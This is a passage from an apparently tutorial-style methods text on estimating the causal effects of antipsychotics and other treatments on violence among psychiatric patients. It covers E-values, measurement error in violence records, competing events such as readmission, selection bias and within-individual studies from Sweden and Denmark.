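Since exchangeability cannot be tested, a developer should ask how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Bounding the effect requires the fewest assumptions. Suppose the record omits severity. Of the 1,000 patients, 47 had the injection and became violent, and nobody knows what would have happened to the 640 who did not have it if they had. The risk if everyone had the injection is therefore between 4.7% (none of the 640 violent) and 68.7% (all of them violent). By the same reasoning, the risk if nobody had it is between 5.7% and 41.7%. The effect could be anything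 from a reduction of 37 percentage points to an increase of 63.

Bounds of this kind always span 100 points and include zero, so they mainly show how much the assumptions contribute. They narrow under the modest assumption that the patients doctors choose for the injection would have, on average, at least as high a risk as the others, whether both groups received it or neither did. The risk with everyone on the injection then cannot exceed 13.2%, and the risk with nobody on it cannot be below 8.9%, so the injection raises the risk by 4.3 points at most. Many clinicians would accept this assumption more readily than the assumption that the record contains every confounder, but it would be wrong if the most dangerous patients tended to refuse the injection.

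The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2016, measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength of association, on the scale of risk ratios, that the confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away entirely. If the confounder has a risk ratio of E with each of them, it can distort the observed ratio by a factor of at most E² / (2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving for E gives:

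E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a protective treatment, the analyst first inverts the risk ratio. In the 1,000-patient example with severity recorded, the risk ratio is 8.4 / 15.0 = 0.56, which inverts to 1.79. The E-value is 1.79 + √(1.79 × 0.79) = 2.97. To account for the whole benefit, a second confounder would need to be about three times as common in one treatment group as in the other and to triple the risk of violence.

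Whether three is large depends on how strong the confounders in psychiatry are. Severe illness was more than five times as common among patients on the injection as among those off it (83% against 16%), and it multiplied the risk of violence by about four or six, depending on treatment. Another confounder that strong could easily erase the benefit.

The OxMIV calculator has an odds ratio of 1.78 for recent addiction treatment, which its developers attributed to confounding. Because the outcome is rare, this odds ratio is close to a risk ratio, and its E-value is 2.96. The injection has almost the same E-value, so a large E-value does not show that a result is causal. An E-value is informative only when compared with a realistic estimate of the confounding that may be present. On wards where more than 15% of patients are violent, the odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio, and the tutorial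 recommends using the square root of the odds ratio instead.

Sampling error has to be considered separately. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* gives more weight to the E-value of the confidence limit nearest to no effect. If the upper confidence limit for the injection were 0.9, its E-value would be 1.46, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result compatible with no benefit.

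Negative controls test for confounding. The analyst repeats the study with an exposure or outcome that should show no effect, so an apparent effect is a sign of bias. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations*, a British study of whether the shingles vaccine protects against dementia, ran the same analysis with flu vaccination. A similar result for both vaccines would have suggested that people who accept vaccines are healthier or more careful than those who don't.

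Flu vaccination could serve the same purpose in a study of antipsychotics and violence. It should have no direct effect on violence, but patients who accept it are probably more willing to deal with health services. If vaccinated patients were less violent after the same adjustments, part of the antipsychotic injection's apparent benefit could be due to this willingness. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the adjustments were sufficient, since flu vaccination is a poor indicator of a psychiatrist's private worries about a patient.

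### Estimating the effect of a modest change in prescribing

"Everyone on the injection" and "nobody on it" are extreme policies that no service is likely to adopt, and they demand the most of positivity. Some researchers therefore estimate what would happen if the probability of treatment shifted from its present level. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, builds prediction models for such "incremental interventions". Let π be a patient's present probability of treatment. The intervention multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ, which changes the probability to:

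q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 2, the probability of the injection rises from 75% to 86% among the severely ill and from 10% to 18% among the less ill. The risk of violence would be 0.857 × 15% + 0.143 × 30% = 17.1% among the severely ill and 4.8% among the less ill. Overall, the risk would fall from 10.4% to 9.7%. Per 1,000 patients, about 92 more would receive the injection and about seven fewer would be violent. A manager may find this estimate more useful than the effect of treating everyone. The manager can also choose δ to fit a budget. For example, treating half of all patients corresponds to a δ of about 2.8.

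If a service already treats all of its severely ill patients, their probability of treatment π is 1, and the shifted probability q is also 1 whatever the value of δ. The estimate therefore no longer depends on their unknown risk without treatment. The weights also stay small. Under ordinary weighting, a treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as 100 people. With δ = 2, the same patient's weight is δ / (δπ + 1 − π), or slightly under 2.

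When positivity fails, the method cannot answer the original question. It can estimate the result of slightly more or less treatment within the pattern doctors already follow, but not what would happen if a team stopped the injection for the kind of patient who always receives it. Kim also assumes consistency and no unmeasured confounding, so a missing measure of insight or severity biases the estimates as much as before.

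Two other papers from 2025 extend the idea to repeated decisions. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* considers policies that leave alone the patients who would have received the chosen treatment anyway and switch others to it with a certain probability, which can fall to zero where the records show no similar patients who received it. Some of these policies need a stronger form of exchangeability, as do the weights in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*. The usual form requires the records to include the common causes of each treatment and of later symptoms and violence. The stronger form also requires them to include the common causes of treatment at different visits. For instance, a patient's fear of needles may lead him to refuse the injection both at discharge and at six months. If the fear doesn't otherwise affect his symptoms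 or violence, a standard analysis can ignore it, but under the stronger assumption the developer has to measure it.

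## Dealing with unrecorded violence, detention and missing patients

The calculations so far assume that Y, the record of whether a patient became violent, is correct and complete. Real data contain only the violence that somebody noticed and wrote down. They cannot show what patients would have done if nobody had detained or restrained them, and they often leave out patients who refused to take part or lost contact with the service. Any of these gaps can reverse an estimated treatment effect, even if the developer has measured every confounder.

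### What each source of violence data captures

The recorded rate of violence depends heavily on the source. Among patients leaving medium secure units in England and Wales, the cohort used for the DSVM-MSS network, Constantinou and colleagues counted 22.28% of 386 patients as violent over 12 months, mainly from clinical reports, but only 5.18% had violent convictions. In their 2016 report on the same cohort, Coid and colleagues give 22.5% (87 of 387 patients) from staff interviews and clinical notes, and 2.8% (11 patients) from the Police National Computer, which holds convictions and cautions.

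One of the two conviction rates is nearly twice the other. The 2016 report counts only offences committed during follow-up, while the other paper may also have counted convictions that year for older offences. A developer should decide in advance which convictions count, because a model trained on one version of the outcome would be badly calibrated for the other.

Much of the violence missing from police records was minor. Of 112 incidents that staff described in interviews, 79% were slaps, kicks, bites and the like. Coid and colleagues point out that hostels and specialist units often deal with such incidents themselves and make no formal record. In three cases, however, the police records contained violence that the interviews and notes had missed. One patient had convictions for five counts of rape, although the staff interviews had revealed no sexual violence.

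| Source | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | Offences that someone reported, police pursued and a court proved | Minor assaults, incidents that staff handle themselves, recent offences still awaiting trial |
| Police suspicions and arrests | The same, plus cases that never reach court | Violence that nobody reports (and some suspects are innocent) |
| Ward incident reports | Aggression that staff see and have time to write up | Assaults out of sight of staff, anything after discharge |
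| Staff interviews and clinical notes | Minor or domestic violence that the patient's team hears about | Violence by patients who have lost contact with the team |
| Interviews with patients and people close to them | Private violence that never reaches an official | Acts that people deny or forget, and everyone who refuses an interview |

Official records miss serious violence too. In the MacArthur study, researchers interviewed American patients, and someone who knew each patient well, every ten weeks for a year after discharge. They also collected arrest and rehospitalisation records. Heilbrun and Witte (1999), in *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study*, report that 4.5% of the patients had committed serious violence according to official records alone, compared with 27.5% when the interviews were added. Serious violence meant causing an injury, using a weapon, making a threat with a weapon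 in hand or committing a sexual assault. For less serious aggression, the figure rose from 8.8% to 56.1%.

Interviews alone can miss more violence than records do. In *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women*, 14% of the women reported ever being charged with violence, but the official register showed such charges against 27%. Of the women with a registered charge, 71% did not mention it.

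Researchers usually combine sources by counting any violence that at least one of them reports. Lidz, Banks and colleagues (2007), in *Violence and mental illness*, found that this method gives the right number of violent people but far too few incidents. It therefore suits a yes-or-no outcome, such as any violence within 12 months, better than a count of assaults.

The choice of source also changes what a treatment effect means. If staffed hostels deal with assaults in-house, moving patients there from private flats would reduce convictions even if the patients hit people just as often.

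### When treatment changes what gets recorded

Suppose an injection halves the true risk of violence, from 20% to 10%. A nurse sees treated patients every month and hears more about what they do, so the service records violence by 40% of the violent patients in the treated group but only 25% in the untreated group. It therefore records violence by 4% of all treated patients (40% of 10%) and 5% of all untreated patients (25% of 20%). The injection appears to prevent violence by one patient in every 100, when it actually prevents violence by ten.

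If the service recorded 25% of the violent patients in both groups, the records would show violence in 2.5% of treated patients and 5% of untreated patients. The relative reduction would be right, but the absolute reduction would be a quarter of its true size. If the service recorded more than half of the violent patients in the treated group and 25% in the untreated group, the injection would look harmful. Randomising patients would not prevent this, because the difference in recording arises after treatment starts.

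Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe this problem with two error rates for each treatment option. Let α be the chance that a non-violent patient has a false record of violence, and β the chance that a violent patient has no record. Then:

recorded risk = (1 − β) × true risk + α × (1 − true risk)

Rearranging gives the correction:

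true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β)

The example has no false records, so α is 0. β is 0.60 for treated patients and 0.75 for untreated patients. The corrected risks are 4% / 0.40 = 10% for treated patients and 5% / 0.25 = 20% for untreated patients.

Guerdan and colleagues train a prediction model by building the same correction into the penalty for wrong predictions. Each treated patient with a record of violence counts as 2.5 violent patients and minus 1.5 non-violent ones. Among 1,000 treated patients, 40 have a record, so the model learns from 100 violent patients and 960 − 60 = 900 non-violent ones, the true numbers. The method also reweights patients by their probability of treatment to adjust for measured confounding.

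Their real-world example is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care by predicting their future medical costs, as a proxy for medical need. Among patients in need, this proxy missed 39% of those outside the programme but only 13% of those enrolled. Among patients not in need, it wrongly indicated need in 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those enrolled. This pattern is consistent with closer supervision increasing spending regardless of need. In experiments using data from trials in healthcare and employment, models that corrected only for recording errors, or only for treatment effects, remained unreliable.

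The correction depends heavily on the error rates. If a developer believed that the service recorded 35% of violent untreated patients instead of 25%, the estimated reduction in risk would shrink from ten points to about four. If 1% of non-violent patients had a false record and the developer assumed that none did, the "corrected" risks would be about 12% for treated patients and 23% for untreated patients. Guerdan and colleagues offer ways to estimate the rates from assumptions about the true risk of particular kinds of patient. A service could instead interview a random sample from each treatment group and compare the answers with its records, but this takes many interviews. Among 200 treated patients, only about 20 would have been violent, so the 95% confidence interval for the recording rate would run from roughly 20% to 60%.

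### Policing, ward practice and ethnicity

The basic correction assumes that error rates depend only on treatment and on whether the patient was violent. But police and ward staff may record violence by some kinds of patient more readily than others, which would violate this assumption.

On wards, staff often use the Staff Observation Aggression Scale–Revised, a short form that scores an incident's severity up to 22 points. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* reports that staff on the forensic wards it studied completed the form when they witnessed an incident or were its target, so an assault in a bedroom at night could easily go unrecorded. *Reporting Incidents in the Psychiatric Intensive Care Unit*, a study of an Italian hospital, lists under-reporting by staff among its possible limitations. *Increase in coercive measures in psychiatric hospitals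 in Germany* reports that only 10 of 31 hospitals had introduced the scale for regular use. If a developer pooled data from all 31 and treated a missing form as a day without violence, the model would learn differences in recording between hospitals as if they were differences in violence.

Where violence happens in the community affects who hears about it. Heilbrun and Witte cite a study of psychiatric emergency patients in which 75% of violent incidents involving women took place at home, compared with 57% of those involving men. Police records therefore probably miss more of the women's violence, so a model trained on arrests would tend to underestimate women's risk of violence.

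Uneven policing of ethnic groups would have a similar effect. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups become violent, but police record 25% of the violent patients in one group and 35% in the other. The recorded risks are 5% and 7%. A model trained on these records would score patients in the more heavily policed group higher and would appear well calibrated when tested on similar records. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would not remove the difference if other predictors, such as address or past arrests, reflected the uneven policing.

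Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca, in *Out of their minds?* (2023), argue that models for predicting violence could produce many false positives in disadvantaged communities, and that their predictions could become self-fulfilling. A high score could lead to closer supervision, which would uncover more violence and raise the next score. They base this argument on evidence of bias in other uses of AI and do not measure the effect in forensic psychiatry, where they knew of no AI tool in routine use.

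In the medium-secure cohort, interviews and notes showed violence by 26.0% of patients from minority ethnic groups and 20.2% of white patients. Coid and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, about −3 to +14 percentage points, includes both no difference and a large one. Even a clear difference could reflect either how patients behaved or what staff noticed and recorded.

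Comparing sources within each group can help. A gap between groups that appears in arrests but not in patients' own accounts would suggest uneven policing. But the accuracy of self-reports also varies between groups. *Paranoid Ideation and Violence* cites criminological research that found people's accounts of their own offending highly valid, especially for men and for white and Black participants, but least valid for Asian women.

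### Detention, restraint and sedation

A competing event is one that makes the outcome impossible, such as death from another cause. Detention in hospital fits this definition only partly, because patients can still assault staff or other patients there and may leave within weeks. If the outcome is violence in the community, readmission prevents it for as long as the patient stays in hospital. If the outcome also includes violence in hospital, readmission changes the patient's surroundings and probably makes any violence more likely to be recorded.

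*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines three effects that researchers can estimate when competing events occur. Y(a) is 1 if a patient would be violent in the community under treatment a, and D(a) is 1 if the patient would be readmitted before any violence. Y(a, d = 0) is whether the patient would be violent under treatment a if nobody were ever readmitted.

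- The total effect, P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1), counts readmitted patients as non-violent while they are in hospital.
- The direct effect, P(Y(1, d = 0) = 1) − P(Y(0, d = 0) = 1), is the difference the treatment would make without any readmissions. Researchers who censor patients at readmission are aiming at this effect.
- The effect on the composite outcome, the probability of Y(a) = 1 or D(a) = 1, counts readmission as a bad result alongside violence.

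The three can differ in direction. Suppose an injection has no effect on behaviour, but the nurses who give it notice relapses. Of 1,000 patients, 300 relapse with or without the injection. Only relapsed patients who stay in the community become violent, and 60% of them do. Teams readmit 20% of relapsed patients who are not on the injection and 60% of those who are, always before any violence, and keep them in hospital for the rest of the year.

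| Outcome within a year | No injection | Injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in the community (total effect) | 14.4% | 7.2% | −7.2 points |
| Readmission | 6.0% | 18.0% | +12.0 points |
| Violence or readmission (composite) | 20.4% | 25.2% | +4.8 points |
| Violence if nobody were readmitted (direct effect) | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0 |

The programme halves violence in the community, so a manager concerned with public safety could reasonably welcome the total effect. But it does so by detaining more people, and a doctor would be wrong to read the result as a drug effect. Young and colleagues recommend also estimating the effect on the competing event, which here would show the extra readmissions. In the prostate cancer trial they reanalyse, 26 of 125 men on high-dose oestrogen died of the cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on placebo. Another 63 men on oestrogen and 54 on placebo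 died of other causes, so 89 men died in each group.

The direct effect is the hardest to estimate, although it sounds closest to what the drug does. Dropping patients at readmission gives the wrong answer. Of the 820 patients on the injection who were not readmitted, 72 (8.8%) became violent, compared with 144 of 940 (15.3%) off it, even though the true direct effect is zero. The difference arises because readmission removed more relapsed patients from the injection group.

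Weighting corrects this if the record shows who relapsed. Among relapsed patients on the injection, 40% stayed out of hospital, so each of them counts as 2.5 people. Among those not on it, 80% did, so each counts as 1.25. Both groups then have 180 violent patients per 1,000. Weighting needs exchangeability for readmission as well as for the injection, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, those readmitted must have had the same future risk as those left in the community. It also needs positivity. If teams always readmit a patient who threatens someone with a knife, the data cannot show what such patients would have done at home. Young and colleagues add that an effect "without competing events" means little unless someone can describe a realistic way of preventing those events. Here the competing event is readmission, and no service would agree never to readmit anyone.

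Estimating the total effect requires weaker assumptions. A randomised trial that followed everyone would estimate it without adjustment. When a patient leaves hospital again before the year ends, the developer should keep counting any violence until then.

Young and colleagues also caution against hazard ratios, which usually compare the rate of violence at each moment among people who have not yet been violent. If a drug prevents early violence, this comparison still includes some high-risk treated patients who would already have been violent, and so excluded, without the drug. The later rates therefore compare different kinds of people. Comparing the risk of violence by a fixed date, such as 12 months, avoids this.

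In the medium-secure cohort, 15.3% of patients on conditional discharge with restrictions had been violent by 12 months, compared with 28.4% of the rest. The justice secretary can recall restricted patients to hospital, and detaining them again quickly may have prevented some assaults. These patients may also have differed in other ways, such as how long teams had kept them in hospital before discharge.

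Restraint and sedation on a ward raise the same choices, but last for hours instead of months. The total effect makes sense for a ward manager comparing two programmes under normal practice, with the number of restraints reported beside it. A composite of assault and restraint would make a ward that restrains patients early look more violent than one that talks them down, even if both faced the same threats. Estimating violence "without restraint" would require knowing which patients were about to attack when staff stepped in. Excluding restrained patients would remove many of those at highest risk.

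### Patients who never enter the data or drop out

Most datasets begin with people a service has already selected. Of 788 discharges from the English and Welsh medium secure units, only 409 were to the community. The other patients went to low or high security or to prison, so the cohort's figures describe about half of those who left.

Selection can also create a false treatment effect, because discharge is a collider when it depends on both treatment and the patient's risk. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 inpatients are on an injection that has no effect on violence, and that half of the patients on it and half of those off it are impulsive. After discharge, 30% of impulsive patients and 10% of the others would become violent, so the true risk is 20% with or without the injection. The team discharges everyone who is not impulsive. Because it believes that the injection makes impulsive patients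 safer, it discharges 80% of those on the injection and 20% of those off it. Among discharged patients, about 19% of those on the injection and 13% of those off it would become violent, so the injection would appear to increase violence.

| Group | In hospital | Discharged | Violent after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, impulsive | 250 | 200 | 60 |
| Injection, not impulsive | 250 | 250 | 25 |
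| No injection, impulsive | 250 | 50 | 15 |
| No injection, not impulsive | 250 | 250 | 25 |

Among discharged patients, 85 of 450 on the injection (18.9%) become violent, compared with 40 of 300 off it (13.3%), so an injection that has no effect looks harmful. Adjusting for impulsiveness removes this bias, as does counting each discharged impulsive patient as 1.25 people if on the injection and 5 if off it. Neither method works if nobody recorded impulsiveness, or if the team discharged no impulsive patients who were off the injection.

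Studies that interview patients also lose those who refuse. The MacArthur study admitted only patients aged 18 to 40 and excluded anyone who had spent 21 days or more in hospital before researchers approached them (University of Virginia School of Law, *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*). *The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study Revisited* (Torrey, Stanley and colleagues, 2008) is a debate between two critics and the study's researchers. The critics point out that 43.7% of eligible patients with schizophrenia refused to take part. They argue that people who are paranoid or do not recognise their illness are more likely both to refuse and to be violent, so selection "almost certainly" explains why patients with schizophrenia appeared less violent than those with depression or bipolar disorder.

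The researchers called this pure speculation and said the critics should have worked out how violent the refusers would need to be. With invented figures, if 15% of participants with schizophrenia and 25% of patients with other diagnoses were violent, about 38% of the refusers would need to be violent to close the gap, two and a half times the rate among participants with schizophrenia. This is high but not absurd for a group that may include many untreated, paranoid patients. The critics' "almost certainly" is too strong, but the study cannot rule out their explanation.

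Other patients agree to take part but are later lost to follow-up. In the medium-secure cohort, researchers lost 22 of the 409 patients by six months and another 43 by twelve. The 12-month violence rate of 22.5% is still based on 387 patients, so it counts anyone lost after six months as non-violent unless violence had already been reported. If the 65 lost patients committed no unreported violence, the rate among all 409 would be 21%. If all 65 were violent, it would be at most 37%.

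Developers can give more weight to patients who stay in contact and resemble those who drop out. If only half of the patients using stimulants remain, each remaining one counts as two. This works if the missing patients had the same risk as the remaining ones with the same history, but it fails if people disappear because they have hurt someone and are avoiding the police. Heilbrun and Witte report that dropout did not explain the fall in violence over the MacArthur study's year of follow-up, which is somewhat reassuring about that study. Police records can identify some of the missing violence because they do not depend on a patient's cooperation. In the medium-secure cohort, they revealed violence by a person who had broken off contact with services and whom the researchers could not follow up.

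## Estimating the effect of treatment on violence

After defining the treatment and finding a usable record of violence, a developer estimates how much the treatment changes the risk. Randomised trials would be the best evidence, but few have measured violence. Most estimates come from records of ordinary care, where researchers have to find comparisons that are as fair as possible.

### Why few trials measure violence

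Violent crime is too rare for a trial of normal size to detect a treatment effect. If 2% of patients would be convicted of a violent offence within a year, and a drug lowered this to 1.2%, a trial would need about 3,850 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The European First Episode Schizophrenia Trial (EUFEST) took six years and 49 centres to recruit nearly 500 patients (Szmulewicz, Martínez-Alés and colleagues, 2024, *Antipsychotic drugs in first-episode psychosis*). At that pace, recruiting 7,700 patients would take about 90 years.

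The patients who matter most for estimating the effect of treatment on violence are also the hardest to recruit into trials. Hostile patients are less likely to consent or to stay in a trial, and many trials exclude people at high risk. Some patients need treatment so urgently that giving them a placebo would be unethical.

The best trial evidence on antipsychotics comes from a 2012 review by Leucht and colleagues, who pooled placebo-controlled trials of the drugs for preventing relapse in schizophrenia. Five trials with 403 participants reported aggression. Over up to two years, 2% of patients on antipsychotics were aggressive, compared with 12% on placebo, a relative reduction of 83%. Randomisation makes this comparison fair, but it rests on only about 28 aggressive patients if the arms were equal in size. Aggression in a trial is also a much broader outcome than a violent conviction.

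Doctors reserve clozapine for psychosis that other drugs have not helped. The review *Rethinking Clozapine* reports that an American guideline recommends it for people with schizophrenia and persistent hostility or aggression, and that sedation does not fully explain the drug's effect on aggression.

Researchers can avoid recruiting new patients by linking an old trial to crime registers. In *Reduction of crime in first-onset psychosis* (2013), Stevens, Agerbo and colleagues did this with the Danish OPUS trial of specialised early treatment. But OPUS had only 547 patients. If 10% of the control group offended, a trial of that size could reliably detect a fall to 4% but not to 6%.

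### Comparing patients with themselves

A within-individual design compares the same person's violence in periods on and off a treatment. Suppose person i commits rᵢ violent acts a year off the drug and θ × rᵢ on it, and spends Tᵢ₀ years off it and Tᵢ₁ years on it. The expected share of this person's violent acts that fall in the treated periods is:

θTᵢ₁ / (θTᵢ₁ + Tᵢ₀)

The personal rate rᵢ cancels out. If the drug halves violence (θ = 0.5) and two men each spend two years on it and two years off it, a third of each man's violent acts should fall in the treated years, even if one man is ten times as violent as the other. The analyst chooses the θ that best fits the shares observed in the whole sample.

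Genes, childhood, sex and long-standing personality traits all act through rᵢ, so the design removes their influence without anyone measuring them.

In this design, the estimate comes only from people who were violent and spent time both on and off the drug. People who were never violent have no share to calculate, and people who were always on the drug, or always off it, have the same share whatever θ is.

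### Estimates from Sweden and Denmark

The first national study of this kind, published in 2014, linked prescriptions to criminal convictions for 82,647 people in Sweden who had a prescription for an antipsychotic or mood stabiliser between 2006 and 2009. It counted patients as on treatment between two prescriptions collected no more than four months apart.

Later studies varied the population and the outcome. *Association Between Prescription of Major Psychotropic Medications and Violent Reoffending* (Chang, Lichtenstein and colleagues) followed 22,275 people released from Swedish prisons, of whom 4,031 reoffended violently. *Associations between individual antipsychotics and the risk of arrests and convictions* (Sariaslan, Leucht and colleagues, 2022) followed 74,925 people for up to eight years and compared ten drugs. The 84% who were never arrested for violence contributed nothing to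 the main estimate. In Denmark, *Associations between antipsychotics and risk of violent crimes and suicidal behaviour* (Herttua, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) studied people with personality disorders, 79,253 of whom had collected an antipsychotic.

The most recent study, *Association of psychotropic medications with the use of coercive measures and recidivism* (Sitter, Savinen and colleagues, 2026), used roughly yearly reports on 2,690 people in Swedish forensic care. It related the drugs listed in one report to events recorded in the next, so that treatment came before outcome.

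Bhavsar, Kosidou and colleagues (2020), in *Clozapine Treatment and Offending*, used a simpler, related design, the mirror-image study, which compares a period after treatment starts with a matching period before it. Their sample included 1,004 people starting clozapine and 2,258 starting olanzapine.

| Study | Outcome | Treatment | Ratio, on v off treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish study of 2014 | Violent conviction | Antipsychotics except clozapine | 0.55 (0.47–0.64) |
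| Chang and colleagues | Violent reoffending | Antipsychotics | 0.58 (0.39–0.88) |
| Sariaslan and colleagues | Violent arrest | Antipsychotics | 0.57 (0.55–0.59) |
| Herttua and colleagues, men | Suspected violent crime | Antipsychotics | 0.60 (0.55–0.63) |
| Herttua and colleagues, women | Suspected violent crime | Antipsychotics | 0.90 (0.79–1.01) |
| Sitter and colleagues | Any reoffending during care | Newer ("atypical") antipsychotics | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
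| Bhavsar and colleagues | Violent offences | Clozapine, after v before starting | 0.13 (0.05–0.34) |

Most of these ratios correspond to about 40–45% less violence during treatment. The Danish figure of 40% applies only to men. Among women the reduction was 10%, and the interval includes zero.

The 45% reduction in the 2014 study was for violent crime convictions. For suspected violent crimes, the reduction was 26%. Sariaslan and colleagues found a 43% reduction in violent arrests in a cohort with the same birth years and an overlapping study period. They followed people for longer and left out time in hospital, which may explain part of the gap between 26% and 43%.

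Comparing people with themselves on and off treatment can reverse the result of comparing them with others. Among Danish men with personality disorders, those who took antipsychotics had 1.95 times the rate of suspected violence of those who did not, and among women the ratio was 3.11, presumably because doctors gave the drugs to people who were already more troubled. A similar reversal may apply to addiction treatment, which was associated with more violent crime in the OxMIV data. When Chang and colleagues compared released prisoners with themselves, the rate of violent reoffending was about half as high during periods on addiction medication (ratio 0.48, interval 0.23–0.97). The populations differ, but the contrast supports the OxMIV developers' view that confounding explains their result.

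The same relative reduction can prevent very different numbers of offences, depending on the rate without treatment. Released prisoners committed 94.7 violent reoffences per 1,000 person-years while off antipsychotics. If the association is causal, a 42% reduction would prevent about 40 of these, or one for every 25 years of treatment. In the broader cohort of Sariaslan and colleagues, the lowest rate off treatment was 26 per 1,000 person-years, apparently for convictions. Their estimate for convictions implies that treatment would halve this rate, preventing one conviction for every 77 years of treatment.

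Clozapine had the strongest association with lower violence in several of these studies. In the comparison of ten drugs, the ratio for violent arrests was 0.38 for clozapine and 0.84 for quetiapine. Among forensic patients, the odds of reoffending were 51% lower on clozapine, but this difference did not appear during outpatient periods. Patients on clozapine need regular blood tests, so closer monitoring could explain some of the difference. Sitter and colleagues think monitoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation in forensic care, where staff watch everyone closely.

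The ratio of 0.13 from the mirror-image study is the least trustworthy. Doctors tend to start clozapine when a patient is doing very badly, and many patients would improve from such a low point anyway. If patients were violent in one year out of every five, at random, and doctors started an ineffective drug after each violent year, the rate would fall from one violent year before treatment to an average of 0.2 after it, giving a ratio of 0.2 without any drug effect. The comparison with olanzapine helps a little, since doctors also start that drug in bad periods, and its reduction was much smaller, with a ratio of roughly 0.6. But clozapine is for patients whom other drugs have failed, so their low points may be lower.

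### Reasons for starting and stopping

A within-individual comparison is still confounded by anything that changes over time and affects both treatment and violence. For example, a man might use stimulants in three months of the year and be four times as likely to be violent in those months. He takes an ineffective drug in eight of the nine months without stimulants, but in only one of the three months with them. If his rate of violence is one unit in a month without stimulants, it totals 12 units over the nine treated months and nine units over the three untreated months. The ratio of the monthly rates is 0.44, so the drug appears to prevent more than half of his violence.

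The bias can also make an effective drug look harmful. Suppose the drug halves his violence, and his doctor prescribes it in all three bad months and three of the good ones. The ratio is then 1.25.

*Triggers for Violent Criminality in Patients With Psychotic Disorders* (2016) used a within-individual design to measure how large such changes are in real life. The study included 34,903 Swedes with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, 29,692 with bipolar disorder and 2,763,012 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. It compared each person's odds of violent crime in the week after an event with their odds in earlier weeks.

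The odds of violent crime were 3.0 to 4.0 times as high after substance intoxication, depending on diagnosis, and 3.5 to 4.8 times as high after an accidental injury. The death of a parent multiplied the odds by 5.0 in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders and by 1.7 in people without a diagnosis. Being a victim of violence was the strongest trigger. It raised the risk 12-fold in schizophrenia and eight-fold in the other two groups, according to *Female Forensic Patients May Be an Atypical Sub-type of Females*, which summarises the study. Even so, only 70 to 177 people per 10,000 committed a violent crime in the week after exposure to violence.

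These figures do not show that each event caused the violence that followed. Being attacked and attacking someone may be part of the same quarrel. An accidental injury seems an unlikely cause of assault, and may instead be a sign of a chaotic week. *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis* also links recent victimisation to violence, with an odds ratio of 5.81, but that figure does not show which came first either.

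A person's risk of violence can rise several-fold within days, which matters when judging the drug studies. In the study of 74,925 people, the ratio of 0.57 has an E-value of 2.9, so a factor that changes over time could explain the whole association only if it were linked to both treatment and violence by risk ratios of at least 2.9.

Intoxication is linked strongly enough to violence to explain a 43% reduction in violence during treatment, but its link to treatment is probably too weak. Sariaslan and colleagues found that hospital treatment or death from intoxication was only about 9% less common during treatment. If a factor is 1.1 times as common off treatment and quadruples the risk of violence, it can distort the ratio of violence on and off treatment by at most 1.1 × 4 / (1.1 + 4 − 1) = 1.07, or 7%. Severe intoxication therefore cannot explain the reduction. Drug use that never leads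 to hospital might explain more, as might losing a home or a partner.

The researchers also tested for reverse causation. An assault can lead to a prescription, so the assault falls in the untreated period just before treatment and makes the drug look protective. Excluding crimes from the weeks before each treatment period, up to 90 days in Sweden and 30 in Denmark, made little difference. In the 2014 study, the association was also about as strong in people who stopped treatment as in people who started it, with odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.74. If assaults leading to prescriptions were the main explanation, the association should have appeared only in people who started treatment.

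Negative controls were similarly reassuring. Violence was no less common while Danish patients were collecting asthma-type inhalers, or while Swedish patients in the 2014 study were taking common antidepressants (ratio 1.15, interval 0.96–1.37). Regular contact with a pharmacy or doctor therefore does not seem to explain the results. But these controls cannot detect the effect of reasons for stopping that are specific to antipsychotics. For example, someone who stops an antipsychotic because he has become suspicious of his doctor may keep using his inhaler.

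Rezansoff, Moniruzzaman and colleagues (2017), in *Adherence to Antipsychotic Medication and Criminal Recidivism*, followed 11,462 convicted people with schizophrenia in British Columbia for an average of ten years. For each 120-day period, they calculated the share of days covered by the medication a person had collected. Violent offending was 1.58 times as common when people had medication for less than 80% of days as when they had it for more (confidence interval 1.46–1.71).

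Violent offending rose as medication coverage fell, except among people with the least coverage, so medication suppressing violence does not seem to explain the whole pattern. Compared with people who had at least 80% coverage, the rate ratio was 1.73 for those with 60–79%, 2.21 for 40–59% and 2.28 for 20–39%, but only 1.39 for those with less than 20%. The lowest group may include people who were well enough to manage without medication, while erratic collection may be a sign of an unsettled life. Unlike the Swedish studies, this one compared different people with each other, after adjusting for age, education, past offences and use of addiction services. It also estimated some offence dates by assuming a five-month gap before conviction, which can put an offence in the wrong 120-day interval. The results support a link between steady treatment and less violence, but they do not show how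 much violence a service would prevent by raising a patient's coverage from 30% to 60%.

### Emulating a trial that nobody has run

In target trial emulation, the researcher first writes the protocol of the trial that would answer the question, then copies each part as closely as the records allow. The main parts are who is eligible, which treatment strategies the trial compares, when follow-up starts (time zero) and how long it lasts, and what quantity the trial estimates (the estimand).

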